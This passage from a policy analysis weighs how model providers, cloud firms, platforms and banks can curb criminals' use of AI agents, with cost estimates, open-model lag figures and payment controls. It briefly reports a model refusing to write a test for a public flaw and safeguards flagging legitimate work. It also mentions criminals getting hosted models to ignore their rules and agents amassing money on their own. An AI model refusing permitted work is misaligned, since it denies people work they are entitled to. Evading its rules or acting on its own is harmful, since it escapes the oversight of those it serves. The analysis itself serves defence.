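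The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly hand decisions to agents. One of its analysts, Eric Loui, told a conference that even older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the operator gave only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

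But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks the NCSC saw exploited known weaknesses, and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The tools were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than a human. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, although the NCSC warns that this may change.

Posts on underground forums suggest that criminals are moving away from companies that can ban them. The security firm Bitsight studied posts on 16 of these forums from February to August 2026. Getting hosted models to ignore their rules was still the biggest topic, but mentions of open-weight models rose sharply, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*. One seller offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners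 pay the bill. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

Resold access can also be very cheap. One reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, while the official service charged $1.12. The importance of this discount depends on what the operator is doing.

A bulk fraudster might send a million emails with ordinary software and use an agent only to handle replies. If 100 people reply and each conversation uses 20,000 tokens, the model costs $2.24 at the official price and 11 cents from the reseller, counting input alone. If agents raise the fraudster's takings to $100 per million emails, as considered earlier, closing every reseller would remove about 2% of that, because the fraudster would have to pay the official price.

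An agent that looks for flaws in a company's network reads far more. At an assumed 500 million tokens per target, attacking 1,000 companies would cost $560,000 at the official price and $26,500 at the resold one. Providers could therefore make indiscriminate hacking much less attractive by detecting stolen keys quickly, though this would hardly affect scams.

### How far behind are the open models?

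Losing access to hosted models is a limited penalty because open-weight models are only months behind. An independent test described in Lawfare found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with American models released six to nine weeks earlier, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag across many abilities at about three months in October 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to eight months that December.

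Both averages are now a year old. In July 2026 open models were approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading hosted ones, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that AISI has also said open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two restricted models from the spring. But hosted models have also improved. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in which two versions of GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no intentional way in.

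The estimated lag of open models behind hosted ones in late 2026 is three to eight months on most tasks, and probably longer on the hardest hacking tasks. Excluding adversaries from hosted models therefore sets them back several months. That delay does almost nothing to prevent phone and text scams, because a hosted model could already pass as human in a five-minute chat in early 2025, and today's open models are well past that level.

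The delay helps much more against serious hackers, if defenders use it. According to 정, participants in Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 129,000 software vulnerabilities from April to July, 33,000 of them high-risk. If an owner fixes a vulnerability before open models can find it, attackers can't use it. But many owners are slow to make fixes, and the NCSC's attackers succeeded with flaws that organisations could have fixed long ago.

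### Checking who rents computing power

An open-weight model still needs hardware to run on. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent computing power above a high threshold, keep records about them and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would spare ordinary businesses these checks.

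In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed broader duties for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have exempted companies with a good programme for deterring abuse from the identity checks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. An older order still supported the identity checks, but the proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

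No cloud company could overlook a customer training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which the revoked order required developers to report. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, the job needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days and costs about $140 million.

A fraudster only needs to run a model that someone else has trained. One server with eight of these chips would cost $16 an hour. Assuming each server could hold 500 conversations at once, a fraudster who wanted 10,000 would need 20 servers, at $320 an hour. Many small software companies rent more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch the fraudster would also cover a huge number of honest businesses. The check would only reveal a name, and a fraudster could easily pass it with a shell company, given how little banks and company-formation firms seem to check.

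KYC for computing power thus mainly helps detect states and large companies that train dangerous models on rented machines, though a state that uses its own data centres avoids it entirely.

### Agents that pay and agents that get paid

Visa and Mastercard both launched schemes for shopping agents in 2025. The details differ, but a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The company behind the agent registers with the card network, which vets it.
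2. A cardholder links a card to the agent, and the bank confirms that the cardholder agreed.
3. The network issues a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set.
4. At the checkout, the agent presents the token. In Visa's scheme it also signs its request, so the shop can tell that an approved agent is acting for a real customer.

This should make it harder for an adversary to shop with other people's cards through an agent. It does little about an agent that persuades someone to send money, because the victim makes the payment. The bank or payment firm that receives the money is better placed to stop that kind of fraud. The spam studies found that a shop that loses its merchant account can struggle to get another, but an impostor can avoid needing one by asking for a transfer to a money mule.

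Hadfield and colleagues suggest going further and limiting agents' access to payment systems in general. Agents would have to pass compliance checks before making transactions, some kinds of transaction would be prohibited, and banks would have procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. The aim is to prevent agents from building up large sums faster than regulators can react, whether on an operator's instructions or on their own.

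They acknowledge that a blocked agent could turn to cryptocurrency, which they see as a serious drawback. Anyone can open a wallet without identification, nobody can reverse a payment, and there is little oversight. Extending KYC across the economy could close some of these gaps, but they consider it onerous and hard to apply uniformly. They would rather start with developers, who could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly approves.

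This is a sensible precaution in case an honest operator's agent goes wrong, but it would not restrain an adversary, who can approve the payment or use a model without that training.

American officials are at an earlier stage. In June, Senator Warner asked the Treasury whether it would examine new payment systems for agents and make their protections at least as strong as existing ones (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). His letter proposes no limits on agents' spending.

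### Ransomware without a bank account

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, nearly always in cryptocurrency, which lets them get paid without a bank. Most eventually want ordinary money, so governments have pressured the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into it.

The United States first sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange for helping ransomware gangs in September 2021, and in April 2022 it sanctioned a much larger one, Garantex. Despite the sanctions, Garantex kept running until police seized its websites in March 2025, and a successor soon appeared. In 2023, with both sets of sanctions in force, ransomware victims paid a record of about $1.25 billion, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis.

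Payments then fell to about $820 million in 2025, roughly a third below the record, although the gangs claimed many more victims than in 2024. Exchange checks may have contributed. German police closed 47 exchanges that did not verify their customers in September 2024, and Chainalysis found that gangs left more of their money in their own wallets that year, apparently because they were nervous about cashing it out. But police had also disrupted LockBit, one of the biggest gangs, another big gang had collapsed, and more victims were refusing to pay, so the totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

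Sanctions on the gangs themselves may work better than sanctions on exchanges, because they deter victims from paying. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned LockBit's alleged leader, which made it legally risky for companies to pay the gang. LockBit's income fell by about 79% in the second half of that year, though the earlier police operation probably caused much of the drop. Still, a company with lawyers and insurers is much more likely to block a payment than an exchange that depends on criminal customers. A pensioner who has been told to buy cryptocurrency for a grandson in jail won't check a sanctions list, so this approach hardly helps against consumer fraud.

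### Honest customers who get refused

Malicious customers are rare, so even an accurate detector will flag mostly honest people. Suppose 100 of every million accounts are malicious, and a provider's system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in 1,000. It would flag about 1,000 honest customers, or about 11 for every malicious one it catches. If the provider bans them all automatically, it needs a very good appeals process. Anthropic lets customers appeal through a form, and a person who fails an identity check can try again or ask for help.

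Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the flagged action. If a business uses the model through its own software, the task stops, which could waste hours of an agent's work.

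Security researchers lose the most from access restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. In its own demonstration in May, the default GPT-5.5 refused to write a test for an already public flaw, while a verified defender got the test. Approval "is not automatic", according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and the company considers applicants' identity, their intended use and their ability to strengthen security more widely. A freelancer will find it harder to meet these criteria than a bank will. OpenAI is now giving some individual researchers early access to Astra, which should help, but those who are turned down can still use an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, as criminals can.

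Identity checks also create sensitive records. The contractor Persona holds the IDs and selfies of Anthropic's customers and collects templates of their facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data is stolen, people can't change their faces as they would a password. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them, though it can look at them when reviewing an appeal. The checks also exclude people who have only digital IDs, which Anthropic doesn't accept, and the hundreds of millions who have no official identification.

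OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, so customers there can't get access by proving they are honest. An honest programmer has to use a local model, an open-weight one or a reseller. This probably makes the problem worse, because demand from honest customers keeps resellers in business, and a provider that finds a reseller's accounts can't easily tell the programmers from the criminals. Selling a basic, well-monitored service in more countries would take some business from resellers, though it would conflict with the American government's wish to limit China's access to AI.

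### Which adversaries each gatekeeper can affect

| Gatekeeper | Careless rule-breakers | High-volume fraudsters | Targeted criminals | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Strong effect | Weak, since older open models suffice | Some delay for hackers, little for impostors | A delay of months, unless they have their own models |
| Cloud providers | None | Weak | Weak | Some, if they train models on rented machines |
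| Platforms and phone companies | Strong effect | Strong if they close accounts quickly | Weak | Weak |
| Banks and card networks | Some | Strong against shops, weaker against impostors who use mules | Some, if banks delay large transfers | Very weak, except against states that steal money |

Model providers have the most influence over people who would not bother to find another model. That group may be large, as with the buyers of ghost-gun kits. A provider that can't stop a determined criminal may therefore still prevent a lot of harm, provided its checks don't drive away a similar number of honest customers.

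High-volume fraudsters can download a model once and use it for years, but they have to keep replacing their phone numbers and accounts. A platform that halves how long fake accounts last therefore hinders them more than an AI company that bans them. Criminals who target specific victims use very few accounts, phone numbers or other resources, and a bank that holds a $500,000 transfer overnight is more likely to stop them than any other gatekeeper.
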